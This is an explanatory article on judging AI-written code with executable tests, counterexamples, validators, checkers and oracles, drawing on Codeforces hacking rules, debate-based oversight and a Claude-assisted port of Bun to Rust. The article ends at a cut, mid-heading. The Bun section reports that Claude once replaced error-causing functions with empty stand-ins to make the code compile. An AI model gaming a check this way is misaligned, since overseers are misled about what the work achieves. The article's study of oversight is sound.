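# Using executable tests to decide whether AI-generated code is correct

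## What it means to claim that code is correct

An executable test is code that runs other code and compares the result with the correct one. Programmers have long written such tests to catch their own mistakes. Tests can also settle a dispute about whether code that a language model wrote is correct, because running the code often shows which side is right.

A dispute over whether code is correct has three roles. The *proposer*, usually a model, offers a *candidate*, which is a program or a patch (a change to an existing program), and claims that it is correct. The *critic* examines the candidate and may claim that it is wrong. The *judge*, a person or another model, gives the verdict. All three work from a *specification*, which states, in words or in a formal language, what the code must do and for which inputs.

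Suppose that the specification asks for a function that takes a non-empty list of whole numbers and returns the largest of them. A proposer offers this candidate, written in the programming language Python:

```python
def largest(xs: list[int]) -> int:
    best = 0
    for x in xs:
        if x > best:
            best = x
    return best
```

The function goes through the list and keeps the largest number so far in `best`. It correctly returns 3 on `[3, 1, 2]`, but it contains a mistake that a hurried reader could easily miss.

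### A claim about every input

"This code is correct" covers far more inputs than anyone has tried. Sinha, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Can Language Models Falsify?*, write such a claim as a set of conditions H and a proposition P. The claim is true when every input that meets the conditions also makes the proposition true:

for every x: H(x) ⇒ P(x)

For the function above, H(x) holds when x is a non-empty list of whole numbers. P(x) holds when the returned value is in the list and no element exceeds it. The claim does not cover inputs for which H(x) is false. The candidate returns 0 for an empty list, but the critic cannot count this as an error because the specification excludes empty lists.

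A *counterexample* is an input for which H is true and P is false, such as the list `[-5, -2]`. Neither element exceeds 0, so `best` keeps its starting value and the function returns 0, which is not in the list. That single run refutes the claim, even though the function fails only when every element is negative. If a tester draws lists of ten numbers, each as likely to be negative as not, about one list in 1,024 exposes the mistake. A tester who tried a thousand such lists would still have more than a one-in-three chance of seeing no failure.

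Less obvious mistakes can be exposed in the same way. Sinha and colleagues use the example of the knapsack problem, in which a program must pick the most valuable set of items within a weight limit. Their faulty program takes the items with the highest value per kilogram first. With a limit of 9 kg, one 7 kg item worth $8, and three 3 kg items worth $3 each, it takes the $8 item and has no room for anything else, although the three smaller items together weigh exactly 9 kg and are worth $9. Anyone can check this by hand, including people who could not have written either the faulty program or a correct one.

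Passing runs do not prove that code is correct. Edsger Dijkstra gave the classic argument in *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970), using the example of a hardware circuit at his university that multiplied two 27-bit integers. There are 2^54 possible multiplications, about 18 quadrillion, and trying them all at some tens of microseconds each would take more than 10,000 years. Users still need every product to be right, because nobody knows in advance which few they will ask for. Dijkstra concluded that one can use testing "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show their absence".

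Taken literally, the remark is too strong. The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out that testing every input proves correctness when the number of inputs is finite, and that a test also settles the particular inputs it covers. A function of two true-or-false values has four possible inputs, and a tester can run all four. Dijkstra's multiplier also has finitely many inputs, but testing them all would take too long. Testing every input to `largest` is impossible because a list can have any length. Passing runs are still evidence, but how strong that evidence is depends on how the tester chose the inputs.

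No program can decide, for every program and specification, whether the program satisfies the specification. This follows from a theorem that the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1951. If a checker could always tell whether a program returns the largest element of a list, it could also tell whether any program A eventually stops. One could write a new program that runs A, discards the result and then returns the largest element, and this program would be correct exactly when A stops. But Alan Turing had already shown that no procedure can tell, for every program, whether it stops. Rice's theorem rules out only a method that works for *all* programs, so it is still possible to prove a particular program correct.

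### Unit tests, properties, type checks and proofs

Programmers have several ways to check a candidate, and they differ in how much of P they cover and for how many inputs. A *unit test*, in the form that matters here, names one input and the result that the code should return for it:

```python
assert largest([3, 1, 2]) == 3
```

The `assert` command stops the program with an error if the statement after it is false. The faulty candidate passes this test. A second test with `[-5, -2]` and the expected answer −2 would catch the mistake, but someone has to think of testing a list with no positive numbers.

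A *property* is a condition that must hold for every allowed input. Nobody has to work out the individual answers beforehand:

```python
def property_holds(xs):
    m = largest(xs)
    return m in xs and all(x <= m for x in xs)
```

The condition covers all non-empty lists, but a run checks it on only a sample of them, supplied by a person or a tool. The condition's wording also matters a good deal. On `[-5, -2]`, the faulty candidate returns 0 and fails the check because 0 is not in the list. If the programmer had left out `m in xs` and required only that no element exceed the result, the faulty candidate would satisfy the property on every list.

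A *type check* examines the text of the program without running it. The first line of the candidate declares that the function takes a list of whole numbers (`list[int]`) and returns a whole number (`int`). A type checker confirms that the rest of the code fits this declaration, and it objects to any use that does not:

```python
largest([3, 1, 2])   # accepted
largest("three")     # rejected before anything runs
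```

This covers every list of whole numbers, but it establishes only that if the function returns anything, it returns a whole number. The faulty candidate passes, since 0 is a whole number.

A *proof* can cover every allowed input and the whole of P. Below is a repaired version of the function in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in program that checks proofs:

```dafny
method Largest(xs: seq<int>) returns (best: int)
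  requires |xs| > 0
  ensures best in xs
  ensures forall i :: 0 <= i < |xs| ==> xs[i] <= best
{
  best := xs[0];
  var n := 1;
  while n < |xs|
    invariant 1 <= n <= |xs|
    invariant best in xs
    invariant forall i :: 0 <= i < n ==> xs[i] <= best
  {
    if xs[n] > best { best := xs[n]; }
    n := n + 1;
  }
}
```

The `requires` line is H and the two `ensures` lines are P. The proof relies on the `invariant` lines, which state that after the loop has processed the first n elements, `best` is in the list and none of those n elements exceeds it. This is true at the start, when n is 1 and `best` is the first element. If it is true for n, one more pass through the loop makes it true for n + 1. When the loop ends, n equals the length of the list, so P follows. This is mathematical induction, which Dijkstra called the only pattern of reasoning he knew of that copes with loops. If the program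 began with `best := 0`, the proof would fail at its first step, because 0 might not be in the list. The proof covers this Dafny program but not the Python version, and it would be of little use if the `ensures` lines failed to express what the user wanted.

### Why acceptance now rests on automated checks

Apart from tests, the usual safeguard against faulty code has been review by a second programmer, but language models have strained it by producing so much code to read. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, stated in the prospectus for its stock-market listing that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to its code in September 2026. In the three months ending that month, the average daily volume of code per engineer was more than 45 times that of 2024. These figures are self-reported, and *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (Infobae, 2026)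 notes that Anthropic does not define a "contribution" in the prospectus and warns there that no third party has verified several of its operating metrics. *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (EconoTimes, 2026) cites Google's own figure for April 2026 of 75% of new code, subject to engineers' approval and up from 50% the previous fall.

In its June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic expected human review to become the bottleneck if people cannot read code as fast as Claude writes it. An automated Claude reviewer already reads every proposed code change at the company. Anthropic estimated that this reviewer would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai.

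Evidence from other companies is similar but less dramatic. Kerner (2026), in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, describes a survey, sponsored by a vendor of code-review software, of 377 engineers and engineering leaders. In it, 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software, and 47% said their organizations rely on AI agents to review code that the same agents wrote. Inc. Russia reports that in the same survey, 82% said staff still review most or all AI-generated code by hand, but 58% grasp only its general intent, and 11% mainly check that it runs and passes its tests.

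*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) goes further, stating that oversight "collapses onto a single surface: the automated test suite". That looks premature as a description of the whole industry, given the 82%. It fits the case they study much better, in which an agent builds a whole system from a specification and produces more code than any developer can review.

The more components a program has, the less likely it is that all of them are correct. Dijkstra gave a formula for this. If each of N components is correct with probability p, independently of the others, the whole program is correct with probability p^N. With 500 components that are each 99% likely to be correct, that probability is below 1%. So as an agent writes more code, people need to be more certain of each piece but have less time to check it.

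### Where the proposer and the critic come from

The arrangement of proposer, critic and judge comes from work on the broader problem of how people can supervise AI systems whose answers they cannot assess unaided. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training two agents against each other in a zero-sum game. Both agents see a question and give an answer. They then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie in such a game, which the paper treats as an empirical question.

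The two-move version of the game fits a dispute about code closely. Given a question q, one agent puts forward x, the other replies with y, and a judge J applies a quick mechanical check. The first agent can win if

∃x ∀y: J(q, x, y) = 1

that is, if some x survives every possible reply. Now let q be the specification, x the candidate and y an input. Let J return 1 when the specification does not allow y, or when the candidate does the right thing on y. The "for every y" is then the universal claim from the beginning of this section, and against a perfect critic the proposer can win only with a correct program.

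Longer debates can reduce a very large question to a very small one. In an example from the 2018 paper, one agent, Alice, states how many primes there are below some huge number and how many of them lie in the lower half of the range. If her total is false, her count for one of the halves must also be false, and her opponent, Bob, points to that half. Alice then has to split that half in the same way. For a range of about a billion numbers, thirty rounds lead to a single number, and the judge, J, only has to check whether that number is prime. Similarly, a novice who could not judge a single move in a game of Go can still count the score at the end.

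These examples show what is possible in principle, with perfect players. In the same paper's modest experiment, two agents competed to convince a weak image classifier which handwritten digit a picture showed. With six pixels of the image visible, the debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%. The agents did not argue in words, and the task did not involve code. The theory also had a gap, because the honest agent might have needed an exponential number of computing steps to make its case. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols in which a polynomial number is enough.

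Code suits the arrangement because the parties can settle part of the dispute by running it. When the critic names `[-5, -2]`, the judge runs the candidate and sees that it returns 0, without having to weigh the parties' eloquence. The judge must still decide whether the specification allows that list and whether the answer should have been −2. Both questions are trivial here, but in real software the right answer can be hard to establish. Testers call this the *oracle problem*, an oracle being whatever tells them the right result for a given input.

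The judge can be less certain when the critic finds no failing input. The formula assumes an opponent who would find any failure that exists, but an actual critic may have missed one. If the critic still insists that the code is wrong but cannot name an input, the judge has only the arguments to go on, and how well model judges do with arguments alone has to be tested by experiment.

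## How to rule on a claimed counterexample

When a critic names an input that they claim makes a program fail, the judge can check the claim. The judge confirms that the specification allows the input, runs the program on it, determines the correct result, compares it with the program's output, repeats the run and records a verdict. Skipping a step can lead the judge to reject a correct program or dismiss a real failure.

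The knapsack problem from the previous section can serve as the test case. Suppose the specification is this: given a capacity in kilograms and a list of items, return the greatest total value of a set of whole items that together weigh no more than the capacity. There are 1 to 20 items, and the capacity, weights and values are whole numbers from 1 to 100. The proposer offers this candidate:

```python
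def best_value(capacity, items):      # items: (weight, value) pairs
    total = 0
    by_density = sorted(items, key=lambda it: it[1] / it[0], reverse=True)
    for weight, value in by_density:
        if weight <= capacity:
            capacity -= weight
            total += value
    return total
```

The critic claims that the code fails when the capacity is 9 kg and the items are one of 7 kg worth $8 and three of 3 kg worth $3 each. Sinha and colleagues use this case to introduce REFUTE, their benchmark of how well models find counterexamples.

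Programming contests routinely rule on claimed counterexamples. On the contest site Codeforces, competitors can "hack" another competitor's solution by submitting an input they expect it to fail on. The author of the solution is the proposer, the hacker is the critic, and the site's software is the judge. *Codehacks* (Hort and Moonen, 2025) counted 1,002,339 attempts up to November 2024. The site's creator, MikeMirzayanov, posted contest rules around 2012 that cover nearly every step below.

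### Check that the specification allows the input

A short program, called a *validator*, can do this check:

```python
def allowed(capacity, items):
    return (1 <= capacity <= 100 and 1 <= len(items) <= 20
            and all(1 <= w <= 100 and 1 <= v <= 100 for w, v in items))
```

The critic's input is valid. An item weighing 0 kg would crash the candidate, which divides each value by the weight, but the crash would not refute the candidate because that input is invalid. The empty list did not refute `largest` for the same reason.

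Under the rules that MikeMirzayanov posted, Codeforces validates every hack automatically. If the test breaks the constraints, the system ignores the attempt and tells the hacker. Hort and Moonen found that about 15% of all attempts ended this way. A guide on Codeforces explains that every problem there must have a validator, which checks even the spaces between numbers. If a number is out of range, the error message gives its name, its value and the permitted range. Problem authors also need the validator for their own tests. The guide cites the 2007 world final of the ICPC, a contest for university teams, as a case where experienced authors made mistakes.

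Models also propose invalid inputs as counterexamples when they cannot test them. When Sinha and colleagues asked for counterexamples to 324 faulty programs, DeepSeek R1 produced 45 invalid inputs and DeepSeek V3 produced 36. These errors disappeared once the models could run code and resubmit after a failed validation.

The validator can contain mistakes. If it is too loose, a forbidden input can count against a correct candidate, and if it is too strict, it can reject a real counterexample before the judge sees it. The judge should compare the validator with the specification whenever either party disputes its result.

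### Run the candidate in a clean, pinned environment

A clean environment contains no files, settings or processes left over from earlier runs. A pinned environment has fixed versions of the language, the libraries and the operating system. Without these precautions, a failure on the critic's computer may be caused by that computer rather than the candidate.

MikeMirzayanov's rules specify the exact compile command for each language and the processor used for judging. Submitted programs may not use the network, start other programs or work in other directories. The organisers take no responsibility for differences between compiler versions, but they let contestants run code on the site's machines beforehand.

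The rules also require a passing program to exit normally with return code 0, stay within the time and memory limits, and print the correct answer. A candidate can therefore fail without printing anything wrong. Hort and Moonen report that about 31% of all hacking attempts succeeded by making the program print a wrong answer and about 9% by pushing it past its time limit. To cause a timeout, hackers often need to submit the largest input the problem permits. A timeout refutes the candidate only if the specification sets a time limit, so both sides need to know the limit and the machine it applies to.

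In the knapsack case, the 7 kg item is worth about $1.14 per kilogram and the others $1 per kilogram, so the candidate takes the 7 kg item first. That leaves only 2 kg of capacity, and the candidate returns 8.

### Establish what the result should have been

The run has shown what the code does, but the correct answer depends on the specification. Here a short argument is enough to establish that answer. If a selection includes the 7 kg item, nothing else fits and the total is $8. If it leaves that item out, the best choice is all three small items, which weigh exactly 9 kg and are worth $9. The right answer is 9, so the candidate is wrong.

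This depends on the words "no more than the capacity". Suppose the specification had only called 9 kg the bag's "breaking point". If a load of exactly 9 kg is acceptable, the answer is still 9. If it is not, the three small items are too heavy together, and the best possible result is 8. The candidate returns 8 in both cases, so running it again can't show which reading is right. Only someone with authority over the specification can decide that, which at a contest is the jury. MikeMirzayanov's rules allow contestants to ask the jury about mistakes and ambiguities in a problem, and the jury can publish an important answer to everyone.

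Some ambiguities do not affect the verdict. If the specification did not say whether the program may take part of an item, the right answer could be $9 with whole items only, or $10 with two-thirds of a small item filling the last 2 kg. The candidate's answer of $8 would be wrong either way, so the judge could reject it without resolving the ambiguity.

For larger inputs, the judge usually needs a *reference implementation*, a second program for the same task that people trust to be right. Codeforces uses the authors' solution, and a hack that exposes a mistake in that solution causes a system failure. When the contestant Leasier got the message "Unexpected verdict" for a hack, another user explained that a solution marked as correct, not necessarily the jury's main one, had failed the same test. The site later changed the verdict to a successful hack.

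The critic's expected answer deserves at least as much suspicion. Sinha and colleagues told models to write a slow but simple solution and then search for inputs on which its output differed from the faulty program's. On average, 35% of the cases ended in a false counterexample. Invalid inputs caused 14% of these failures, and mistakes in the simple solution caused the other 86%. A judge who trusted the simple solution would therefore have had the wrong expected answer in about 30% of all cases.

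### Compare the results by a stated rule

The knapsack function returns a single number, so an equality test is enough to distinguish 8 from 9. If it had to return the list of chosen items instead, the three small items could appear in six different orders, all equally correct, but an equality test would accept only one. Rejecting any of the other five would be a *false rejection*, in which a correct candidate fails the check. Sinha and colleagues avoided this difficulty by dropping the 152 of their 647 contest problems that either had several correct outputs or required the program to interact with a grader.

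A judge who wants to keep such problems needs a *checker*, a program that decides whether a particular output is acceptable. A tutorial on Codeforces by Zlobober shows how to write one. The example problem asks for the route of greatest total weight between two points in a network, without visiting any point twice. The checker first confirms that the contestant's output is a real route: it starts and ends in the right places, repeats no point and uses only existing connections. It then adds up the weights. After doing the same for the jury's answer, it compares the two totals:

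- If the contestant's total is lower, the answer is wrong.
- If the totals are equal, the answer is right, even if the routes differ.
- If the contestant's total is higher, the checker returns the special verdict "Fail", and the jury has to investigate its own answer.

The tutorial also shows a bad checker, written on the assumption that the jury's answer is right. It would mark a contestant wrong for finding a better route than the jury's.

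A knapsack checker would work in much the same way, and small omissions would matter. If it didn't check for repeated items, a candidate could list the same 3 kg item three times, for a weight of 9 kg and a value of $9. The checker would pass this wrong candidate, which is a *false acceptance*.

Fractions cause trouble even when there is only one right answer. Computers store most decimal fractions approximately, so Python computes 0.1 + 0.2 as 0.30000000000000004, and an equality test against 0.3 fails. The usual remedy is a tolerance, such as one millionth, which both sides should know before the run. Rounding to whole numbers is less straightforward. A commenter on the rules from MikeMirzayanov points out that Delphi rounds 0.5 to 0 and 1.5 to 2, whereas many people learned at school to round both up. If the specification says only "round to the nearest whole number", the parties will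 again disagree about what the code should do.

### Repeat the run

The knapsack candidate returns 8 every time. Other programs behave differently between runs because they use random numbers, depend on the order in which parallel tasks finish, or read uninitialized memory.

The early Codeforces rules let a hacker submit a program that generates the test, but require the program to produce the same test every time, so it cannot base its random numbers on the current time. The candidate's behavior can still vary between runs. In a comment on those rules, a user describes trying to hack a solution that read variables before giving them a value. The solution happened to pass, and the hack counted as a failure.

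A verdict near a time limit can change between runs. In *"Unexpected Verdict" in hacks of Grakn Forces*, feecIe6418 (2020) reported that a hack against their own solution succeeded, but the same solution passed in 982 milliseconds when resubmitted. The user then looked for a test that the solution definitely could not pass, which is a sensible response to a borderline result.

A failure the critic reports can be real even if the program passes a few repeat runs. If a program fails in one run out of ten, and the runs are independent, the chance of ten passes in a row is 0.9^10, or about 35%. A single wrong output in a clean environment refutes a candidate meant to be right every time. The judge can make the failure easier to reproduce by recording the *seed*, the number from which a program generates its random choices.

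When two verdicts on the same code differ, the tests may have changed rather than the program's behaviour. *Same Code, Different Verdict?* (conqueror_of_timosh, 2025) describes an accepted solution that failed on test 23 when resubmitted unchanged, and asks whether the organisers had added tests. When vmpyr's accepted solution was later judged wrong, another user explained that someone's successful hack had become a new test and the system had rechecked all solutions. In that case the later verdict was better supported because it included the new test.

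### Record the verdict

Each challenge can now end in one of five ways:

| Verdict | When it applies | Knapsack example | Effect on the candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuted | The specification allows the input, and the candidate's result breaks it | Capacity 9 kg: the candidate returns 8, but 9 is possible | The judge rejects it and keeps the input as a test |
| Challenge invalid | The specification forbids the input | One item weighs 0 kg | None |
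| Challenge failed | The specification allows the input, and the candidate's result is right | Capacity 8 kg: the critic expects 9, but the three small items are too heavy | It has survived one more test |
| Not reproducible | The judge cannot make the reported failure happen | The critic reports a timeout, but every run by the judge finishes in time | None for now, and the critic may return with better evidence |
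| Specification unclear | The candidate is right on one reasonable reading and wrong on another | 9 kg is the bag's "breaking point" | The judge waits until someone settles the reading |

If the reference implementation turns out to be wrong, the judge has to correct it and compare again before choosing a verdict.

The record should allow a stranger to repeat the ruling. It should include the exact version of the candidate, the complete input, the environment, the expected result and its source, the rule of comparison, and the output of every run. For each hack, Codeforces records the time, both parties, the problem, the test, a description of the judging and the verdict. However, its public interface replaces part of each long input with dots. Hort and Moonen had to discard 104,765 of the 393,382 successful hacks they found because nobody could recover the full inputs.

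Even a careful verdict may need revision. The *Contest Rules* for the 2025 International Olympiad in Informatics, a contest for school pupils, call the reported scores provisional because an appeal or re-evaluation can change them.

### Give the critic a reason to be careful

A critic who can make unlimited claims without penalty may overwhelm the judge with guesses. Codeforces discourages this by making hackers, the contestants who challenge others' solutions, risk something. Under the rules from MikeMirzayanov, contestants must first submit a solution to the problem that passes a small set of preliminary tests. They must then lock their solution, after which they can't correct it, before they can read the solutions of other contestants in their group.

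A successful hack earns 100 points, and a failed one costs 50. The system ignores invalid tests, so they cost nothing. If a valid test has probability p of breaking the solution, the hacker can expect to gain

100p − 50(1 − p) = 150p − 50

points. This is positive only when p is greater than one-third, so on points alone a hacker should attack only with better than a one-in-three chance of being right. The owner of a broken solution loses all points for the problem but may submit a corrected version unless the solution is locked. The new version must pass the hacker's test as well as the original ones.

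Hort and Moonen report that about two in five hacking attempts on Codeforces succeeded and a similar share failed, so roughly half of the valid challenges were right. (Their chart puts successes at 42.1%, but their counts give 39.2%.) These figures do not show how well the penalty for failed hacks works, because they include attempts that carried no penalty. In the site's open hacking phases, hacks neither earn nor lose points, and one Codeforces user mentions 105 failed attempts in a single phase.

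The incentive also leaves some faulty solutions unhacked. qwexd, who wrote a guide to hacking for other users, warns that a wrong solution that nobody hacked can still fail later. After the contest, the system runs the surviving solutions on the full set of tests.

### Match the evidence to the complaint

A failing input is only one kind of objection. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) divides critiques into three kinds: *incorrectness*, *ill-posedness* and *obscurity*. The scheme is designed for comparing models on questions too hard for people to grade in full. Every critique must include a *witness*, which is evidence that a verifier can check without working through the whole answer. The verifier has a fixed limit on effort and upholds the critique, rejects it or leaves it unresolved, but must never uphold a critique whose witness is invalid.

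An incorrectness critique claims that the answer contains a specific error. For code, the natural evidence is a failing input and an explanation of why the result is wrong. The 9 kg case is an example, and the judge can check it with the steps above.

An ill-posedness critique claims that the question itself is contradictory, incomplete or ambiguous in a way that changes the answer. A good witness for ambiguity consists of two reasonable readings and an input on which they disagree. To demonstrate the disagreement, the critic could write one reference program for each reading of "breaking point" and show that they return 9 and 8 on the same input. The runs prove that the ambiguity matters, but they cannot show which program the user wanted. Marro and colleagues drop a question when such a critique succeeds, and neither side wins. A company that needs the software has to clarify the specification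 and ask for a new ruling instead.

An obscurity critique is the claim that nobody can check the answer with reasonable effort because it omits or fails to explain something essential. The witness identifies the gap. For example, a candidate might depend on a database that the proposer has not supplied, so the judge cannot run it. In the scheme, a successful obscurity critique counts against the answer just as an error would. That seems right for code too, since otherwise a proposer could avoid refutation by submitting something nobody can test. MikeMirzayanov's Codeforces rules similarly forbid contestants from deliberately making their code hard to read.

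Marro and colleagues tested the scheme on mathematics, not code. Critics made roughly 620 claims that an answer was wrong. Panels of model judges unanimously upheld 566 of them, rejected 10 and passed 44 to people with advanced degrees in mathematics or computer science. The panels therefore settled most disputes without human help, but agreement among models is weaker evidence than running a program and seeing it return the wrong number.

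Their rules are also stricter than those a judge of code needs. If a critic calls a proof circular when its real fault is a missing case, they reject the critique because the diagnosis is wrong. In the knapsack case, a critic might expect 10 after wrongly assuming that the program may take part of an item. The input still refutes the candidate, because the specification requires 9 and the candidate returns 8.

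## Where the expected answer comes from

In the knapsack case, a few lines of arithmetic showed that the right answer was $9. The right answer is rarely so easy to find. If a program looks for the cheapest schedule for 300 delivery vans, nobody can work out the answer by hand, and running the program shows only what it returns, not what it should return. This difficulty is called the oracle problem. In 1982, the computer scientist Elaine Weyuker described the extreme case, in which people write a program precisely because they don't know the answer.

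*The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, a 2015 survey by Barr, Harman and colleagues, defines an oracle as a function that takes a record of a test (what the tester did and how the program responded) and returns true, false or, for some records, nothing. It compares real oracles with an imaginary one that is always right. An oracle is *sound* if everything it accepts is correct, and *complete* if it accepts everything that is correct. An unsound oracle produces false acceptances, and an incomplete one produces false rejections. In general, testers cannot build an oracle that is both sound and complete.

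The easiest oracle to apply is the rule that a program should not crash. It applies to nearly every program and needs no expected answer, but it misses many errors. In *Executable but Wrong*, Ding (2026) had models write 4,000 pieces of music in Strudel, a music programming language. About 81% of the programs compiled. Of the 2,561 that also ran and left a complete record of their notes, only 639 met every objective requirement in the request, such as the tempo or the number of notes. Catching the other failures requires a source for the expected result.

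### A worked example from a person

The most familiar source is a person who works out a small case and writes the answer into a test, such as `assert largest([-5, -2]) == -2`. This assumes that the person understood the specification as its author meant it and worked out the answer correctly. Small cases make mistakes less likely, but they miss bugs that appear only with large inputs, and the person has to spend time on each new case.

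A second person working separately can catch some of the mistakes. Ding had two reviewers go through 50 reference cases blind, and the first pass succeeded on 45. The other five exposed ambiguities in the documentation. After Ding clarified it, a second blind pass succeeded on all 50. If two careful people disagree about an expected answer, a problem in the specification is a more likely cause than an arithmetic mistake.

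### A second program

A reference implementation can supply an answer for any input it can handle, so nobody has to work out cases one at a time. Running two programs on the same inputs and comparing their results is called *differential testing*. For the knapsack problem, a suitable reference tries every possible selection of items:

```python
from itertools import product

def reference(capacity, items):
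    best = 0
    for chosen in product([0, 1], repeat=len(items)):
        weight = sum(c * w for c, (w, v) in zip(chosen, items))
        value = sum(c * v for c, (w, v) in zip(chosen, items))
        if weight <= capacity:
            best = max(best, value)
    return best
```

A simple reference that tries every selection is easier to trust than the candidate because it contains no clever shortcut, but it is much slower. Twenty items allow about a million selections, which is manageable, but 50 items allow more than a quadrillion. The reference can therefore check a fast candidate only on small inputs, and mistakes that appear only on large inputs will go undetected.

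The method also assumes that the two programs do not contain the same mistake. If both authors misread the specification in the same way, their programs will agree on a wrong answer. Reference programs written by models need particular care, as the faulty simple solutions in Sinha and colleagues' experiment showed.

Ding also worried about a shared misreading. The checker for the music programs ran them through Strudel's official software, so Ding wrote a second interpreter that used none of Strudel's code and compared the two on 100,000 generated programs. Their results matched on all 925,449 musical events in the 99,999 programs that finished. The remaining program exhausted its computing budget, and Ding recorded it as "unknown" rather than a pass.

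### The previous version

When somebody changes existing software, the old version is an obvious source of expected answers. Testers already rely on it when they rerun old tests after a change. As Barr and colleagues point out, they are assuming that everything the old version did was correct.

That assumption works for a change that should only make a program faster, but it fails when the requirements change. Suppose the load in the knapsack program must now weigh *less* than the capacity. With a capacity of 9 kg and the same four items, the right answer drops from 9 to 8. A tester who still compares against the old program will reject a correct new one. The tester can instead apply the new rule to the inputs that the change affects and keep the old answers for all others, but somebody has to specify exactly which inputs are affected.

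The old version may also have been wrong. The tool Daikon runs a program many times and lists conditions that held in every run, which a tester can then check on the next version. For the faulty `largest`, such a tool could report that the result is never negative, because `best` starts at 0. That condition would reject the repaired function on `[-5, -2]`. A person can review the list and remove the incorrect conditions, but Barr and colleagues cite a study in which people misclassified half of the incorrect conditions that Daikon had suggested. People may make similar mistakes when a model proposes expected answers and they are asked only to approve them.

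### The port of Bun

A port in May 2026 tested this approach on a large scale. Bun runs, packages and tests JavaScript code, and consisted of about 535,000 lines in the language Zig. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Sumner used Claude to translate it in 11 days into Rust, a language whose compiler rejects many kinds of memory error. This is an insider's account, since Sumner created Bun and works for Anthropic, which acquired it in December 2025.

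Bun's tests were written in a third language, TypeScript, and did not depend on the language Bun itself was written in, so the team could run the old suite on the new program. On one Linux system, the suite had 60,624 tests, which made almost 1.4 million comparisons. When the team first ran it on their shared test machines, 972 test files failed, and two days later the number had fallen to 23. Sumner merged the new code only after the whole suite passed on all six platforms.

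He also reports that nobody skipped or deleted a test, and that he checked by hand that the tests were really running. These precautions were sensible because at an earlier stage, when the goal was only to get the code to compile, Claude had replaced functions that caused errors with empty stand-ins.

The Zig source served as a second oracle. Separate instances of Claude compared translated files with the originals for differences in behaviour, and Sumner also read much of the code in both versions side by side.

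The port still introduced 19 known regressions (features that had worked before and then broke), which the team has since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one case, an assertion contained code that added a file to a list. Zig runs the code inside an assertion in every build. Rust leaves the equivalent assertion out of release builds, so the program never added the file there, and automatic reloading broke for some web projects. Debug builds worked, so a test run on a debug build could not have revealed the problem.

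In another case, the old program ignored a leftover byte at the end of certain text files, and the new one crashed on it. Running both versions on such a file could have exposed the crash. The old program can produce an answer for any input, while a test suite has answers only for the inputs its writers thought of.

But comparing results cannot expose a mistake that both versions make. The Zig code had an off-by-one error in how it handled long lists of file names, and the port copied it. The error surfaced because the port also contained a placeholder value that cut the limit on stored names from 8.4 million to about 270,000, and real projects exceeded the lower limit.

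The new program sometimes failed a test because the expected answer reflected a limitation of the old one. One test required Bun to report an error for a file with 25,000 levels of nesting. The Rust version needed less memory per level, so it read the file successfully and failed the test. Sumner also counts 128 bugs that occur in the last Zig version but not in the new one. A strict comparison with the old program would mark each of those fixes as a failure.

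Sumner's best evidence outside the tests is that Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code has run on the port since June 17 and "barely anyone noticed". Willison (2026) confirmed in July that a copy of Claude Code contained the port. This is evidence that the parts of Bun that Claude Code uses work correctly, but weaker evidence for the other parts.

### Tests for a repair

When programmers fix a bug, they know the old code is wrong somewhere, and a test for the fix should show where. They therefore run the new test first on the old code and then on the repaired code. They keep the test only if it fails on the old code, which makes it a *fail-before test*.

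Requiring a test to fail before the repair and pass afterwards excludes tests unrelated to the repair. The faulty `largest` already passes `assert largest([3, 1, 2]) == 3`, so that test cannot show whether the function was repaired. The test with `[-5, -2]` fails before the repair, because the function returns 0, and passes afterwards.

However, a test can fail for the wrong reason. Suppose a patch moves `largest` into a new file called `listtools.py`, leaves `best = 0` as it was, and comes with this test:

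```python
from listtools import largest
assert largest([3, 1, 2]) == 3
```

On the old code, the test stops at its first line with an error because the file does not exist. The test therefore fails before the patch and passes after it, as required, even though the bug is still there. A judge can catch this by checking whether the error message shows the symptom in the bug report, which is that the function returned 0 instead of −2. An error caused by a missing file, a missing library or a lost network connection does not show that symptom.

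A test can fail with the right symptom and still have the wrong expected answer. Someone who thinks that "largest" means "furthest from zero" might write `assert largest([-5, -2]) == -5`. This test also fails on the old code, and it passes on a patch that makes the same mistake, so only the specification can show that the answer should be −2.

A patch can also be too narrow. It might return −2 for the list `[-5, -2]` but still return 0 for `[-6, -3]`. Barr and colleagues note that a fix may not solve the problem or may break something else, so the judge should also run the old tests and try other inputs of the kind that caused the bug.

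### A property

A property lets a tester check results without working out any of them, but a wrong program can satisfy a property that asks too little. Suppose the specification asks for a pair of functions, one that shortens text by counting repeated letters, so that `aaaab` becomes `a4b1`, and one that restores the original. A natural property is that decoding undoes encoding. These two functions satisfy it:

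```python
def encode(text):
    return text

def decode(text):
    return text

assert decode(encode("aaaab")) == "aaaab"   # passes
```

A round-trip test checks that `decode(encode(text)) == text`. This property holds for every text if both functions return their input unchanged, so trying more inputs cannot expose the error. It also holds if `encode` writes `4a1b` instead of `a4b1` and `decode` reads the same wrong format. A single worked example, `encode("aaaab") == "a4b1"`, rules out both errors.

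Sometimes a second property rules out the wrong answers that the first one allows. A function that always returns an empty list satisfies the rule that a sorted list must be in ascending order. If the tester also requires the result to contain exactly the elements of the input, only one answer passes for any given list of numbers. The two conditions for `largest` in the first section also allow only one answer.

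In Ding's example, the request asks for bass notes within a certain pitch range. A program with no bass satisfies that rule, since it has no notes outside the range. The request also asks for exactly four bass notes per cycle, which stops a model from "repairing" a wrong note by deleting the part. Neither rule covers whether the music is good, which Ding leaves to the listener.

Testers can look for such gaps by trying the property on trivial programs that return their input unchanged, return nothing, or return the same value every time. If any of these programs passes, the property needs to be stronger. Formal specifications can be incomplete in the same way. Even a strong enough property has to be checked on good inputs, and finding them is a separate problem.

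### A relation between two runs

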